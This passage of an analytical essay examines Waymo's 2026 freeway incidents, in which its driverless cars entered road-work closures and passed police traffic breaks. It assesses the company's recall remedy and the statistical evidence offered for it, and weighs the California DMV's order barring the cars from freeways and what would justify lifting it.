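Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo has not published how its software weighs these choices, but giving construction zones higher priority amounts to raising *P*. Waymo cannot raise *P* without limit, because a car sometimes has to cross a line of cones to avoid a crash or follow a worker's directions.

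In August, Waymo described a further safeguard, a separate system that checks every path the software proposes against traffic laws and physical limits and can block it. This protects well against bad priorities in the software's choice of path, but much less against a closure the car has not recognised, since the path into the closed lane would then appear legal.

### Why a road type is a poor boundary

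A work zone can change which parts of a freeway are open from one night to the next. *Daytime and Overnight Lane & Ramp Closures Scheduled on U.S. 101* (2026), a notice from Caltrans, California's transport department, lists paving closures between Redwood City and Burlingame. Crews would close the northbound right lanes from 9 pm to 5 am from 26 to 29 May, and the southbound left lanes during the same hours from 1 to 12 June. Night work would then stop until 2 July because of World Cup traffic. US 101 was still a freeway during these closures, so by road type it stayed within Waymo's domain.

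An ODD defined by road type also fails to distinguish between driving past a work zone in an open lane and entering the closed lanes. A car has to be able to drive past work zones, because banning that would close many freeways to it for months, but it must stay out of the closed lanes. Under the permissive reading, which includes whatever the text leaves out, both situations are in Waymo's domain. Under the restrictive reading, both are outside it, and a car would have to leave the freeway whenever it detected cones.

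The domain could instead include freeways with work zones beside the open lanes and exclude any lane, ramp or carriageway that is currently closed. The operator would then have to show how its cars identify closures. For planned work, the operator can use notices like the one from Caltrans, and the June remedy included operational changes meant to do this. But crews can start late or close a different lane, and closures after a crash aren't scheduled. In those cases the car has to recognise cones, signs and workers itself.

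A police traffic break is harder still. Patrol cars drive across the lanes with their lights on to slow or hold the traffic behind them, often so that somebody can clear the road ahead. The boundary moves with the patrol cars and isn't marked by cones. No map or notice could contain it, so the car has to recognise what the officers are doing. Billy Riggs, the University of San Francisco professor who defended the cars after the blackout, said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context".

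### What the July return could rest on

Waymo installed the new software between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, before every car had it. Public riders returned on 29 July, first in Phoenix, so the company probably ran cars without them for the preceding five weeks. A spokesperson cited the software updates, and the company also mentioned simulation and testing, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. It promised to bring freeway service back gradually and monitor it closely. Waymo did not publish any results.

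Waymo also did not keep its cars away from roadworks, so it was relying on the repair. It said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that freeway service would resume across the whole service area, "including areas with construction".

Five weeks of driving were too few to show that the repair worked. Public freeway service had run for about 27 weeks before the pause, and the 13 entries fell on three dates, or about one date every nine weeks. If the update had changed nothing, there would still have been a 57 per cent chance of five weeks without an entry. By the 3/*n* rule, Waymo would have needed about 54 weeks without an entry to show with 95 per cent confidence that days with entries had become half as frequent. That figure assumes as much freeway driving as before, but the cars probably drove less without the public aboard. The filing also mentions "other events", so the old rate may have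 been higher.

Waymo could not reasonably keep its cars off freeways for a year, so the evidence had to come from tests built around closures. The entries on 19 April and 18 May came in groups, probably because several cars met the same arrangement of cones and signs and made the same mistake. Driving a hundred cars past one closure is therefore little better as a test than driving one. If the cars pass 30 different layouts without an entry, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on their failure rate at one layout in ten. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred would take about 300 layouts. Simulation can supply that many if the simulated cones and lights look like real ones to the sensors. Test drivers could check a sample of the results at real closures at night, since road agencies publish where the closures will be.

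Night paving in the Bay Area between Redwood City and Burlingame paused from 13 June to 2 July, and Waymo installed the remedy entirely within that period. Cars with the new software could therefore have met that project's night closures only in July. Waymo may have tested at other sites, but it has not said how many closures its cars passed before the public returned.

The service then ran for 14 weeks with no publicly known entry, and in September Waymo added freeways in Austin. Even the old software would have had about a one-in-five chance of going that long without a known entry.

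### The two incidents of November

On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol officers during a traffic break on I-280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

The June remedy had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and the I-280 car was not in one. Waymo had fixed the car's behavior in the situation that caused the recall but had apparently not extended the fix to police on an ordinary stretch of freeway. The measures taken after Phoenix were also too narrow. They dealt with ramp signs and planned closures, and the following month cars got in through a gap between cones.

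The DMV imposed its order on 11 November, and the public learned of it on 17 November. The order bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, but not on surface streets. The DMV found that repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the latest incidents had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions after 18 May, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The earlier restrictions probably include Waymo's own pause from May to July, which the recall filing says the company's committee decided on.

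### No injuries, and an imminent hazard

Waymo responded that the encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and, according to Potter, called them "largely isolated". A regulator should consider the absence of harm, but the DMV's test for an imminent hazard is the likelihood of severe injury, so a hazard can qualify before anyone is hurt.

Sixteen entries without a collision are weak evidence of how likely a collision is. If one entry in twenty ended with a car hitting somebody, there would still be a 44 per cent chance of 16 in a row without a collision. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because cars that entered the same closure on the same night are not independent trials. A worker on foot in a closed lane has little protection from a car at freeway speed.

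The chance of a collision depends heavily on this unknown risk. As a rough projection, sixteen entries in about 41 weeks of public freeway service would mean about ten in six months. If one in twenty entries hits somebody, the chance of at least one such collision in six months is about 40 per cent. If one in a thousand does, it is about 1 per cent. Nobody outside Waymo can tell which figure is closer. Waymo could help by publishing each car's speed and how near it came to the workers.

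The DMV was right to act on the evidence it had. Waymo had tried two sets of corrective measures, and cars had entered closures after both. "Isolated" is also a poor description of entries that came in groups of five, seven and three from cars running the same program. Unlike Waymo's riders, who choose to get into its cars, the crew on US 101 had no choice about being near them.

Because of the order, trips that would have used a freeway now take longer and use surface streets, where injury crashes are more frequent per mile. Some riders will switch to human drivers. These drawbacks would matter more if Waymo could show that it had a working repair.

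### A voluntary pause and an ordered one

Waymo stopped or limited its own freeway driving three times in 2026, and the DMV did so once.

| Date | Who decided | How soon | Where | Who judges the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Waymo | First review a day after the five Phoenix entries | Not stated | Waymo |
| 19 May | Waymo | A day after the seven Bay Area entries | All four freeway markets | Waymo |
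| 11 November | DMV | Six days after the US 101 entries | California | DMV |
| By 17 November | Waymo | After the DMV's order | The other freeway markets | Waymo |

A company can act faster than a regulator because it has its cars' recordings immediately and needs nobody's permission. It can also act everywhere it operates. The DMV's order did not protect road workers in Arizona, Florida or Texas, where Waymo's cars presumably had the same weakness. Waymo deserves credit for stopping freeway service in those states too.

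But a voluntary pause depends on the company wanting one. Waymo acted within a day in May, yet it does not appear to have stopped freeway service in the six days between the US 101 entries and the order. By then a pause would have affected more riders and an additional freeway market, and Waymo had already announced that the problem was fixed. Koopman pointed out another pressure in WFTV's report, which is that Waymo needs freeways to reach airports, "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock". He welcomed the order as firmer than anything regulators had done before.

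The biggest difference is that after the order, Waymo has to persuade the DMV that the problem is solved. In July, it judged its own repair and kept the evidence private. The change would be a clear improvement if the DMV asks for the right tests, but if officials accept a description of new software and some simulation results, their decision would be little better than Waymo's in July.

Under the best arrangement, a company would stop its cars everywhere the same day and report the stop to regulators in each state. The regulator responsible for the roads where people were put at risk would then control the cars' return to those roads and send its decision to other states.

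### What would justify giving freeways back

To have the order lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars recognise roadworks and emergency vehicles on freeways and respond to them safely. According to MyNewsLA, the evidence must also cover "other roadway situations" inside the ODD. The DMV will review the corrective measures and keep the order in force if deficiencies remain. It has not given a timetable or published a threshold that Waymo's evidence must meet.

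The requirement treats work zones as part of the domain, which is reasonable for cars that will have to drive past them. It is also broader than the June recall because it covers emergency vehicles outside work zones. But "other roadway situations" could mean almost anything, so Waymo might not know what to prove, and the DMV could later accept too little.

The DMV could make the requirement more precise by asking separately about each way a car learns of a closure. For planned work, Waymo could use a few weeks of records to report the share of the state's published closures that reached its cars before the cones went out. For unannounced closures, it could test the software on several hundred layouts not used in training, some of them chosen by independent engineers. Highway Patrol officers could stage traffic breaks on a closed road, varying the number of patrol cars and partly hiding their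 lights behind lorries.

Waymo is still testing on public freeways with specialists at the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so it can already collect some evidence there. The useful figure from these drives is the number of closures where the specialist took over, including any where the car would have corrected itself a moment later.

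The DMV could also let Waymo back onto freeways in stages, starting with daytime service. Caltrans scheduled the night closures on US 101 from 9 pm to 5 am, so daytime service would avoid them, though not the daytime work Caltrans also lists. Night service could follow once the cars had handled a set number of real closures with a specialist aboard. Waymo had no daytime-only stage in 2025, when it opened its freeway service around the clock.

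Any test the DMV devises will matter to companies other than Waymo, because California now allows heavy driverless lorries. Aurora plans to have 200 more driverless lorries operating by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). A lorry that failed to recognise a closure would be far more dangerous to a road crew than a taxi that made the same mistake.

On 20 November, nine days after the order, Waymo announced another recall over closed freeway lanes, which confirmed that the June remedy had not been enough. The order appears to have still been in force in early December 2026, and neither Waymo nor the DMV had announced a date for the cars' return.
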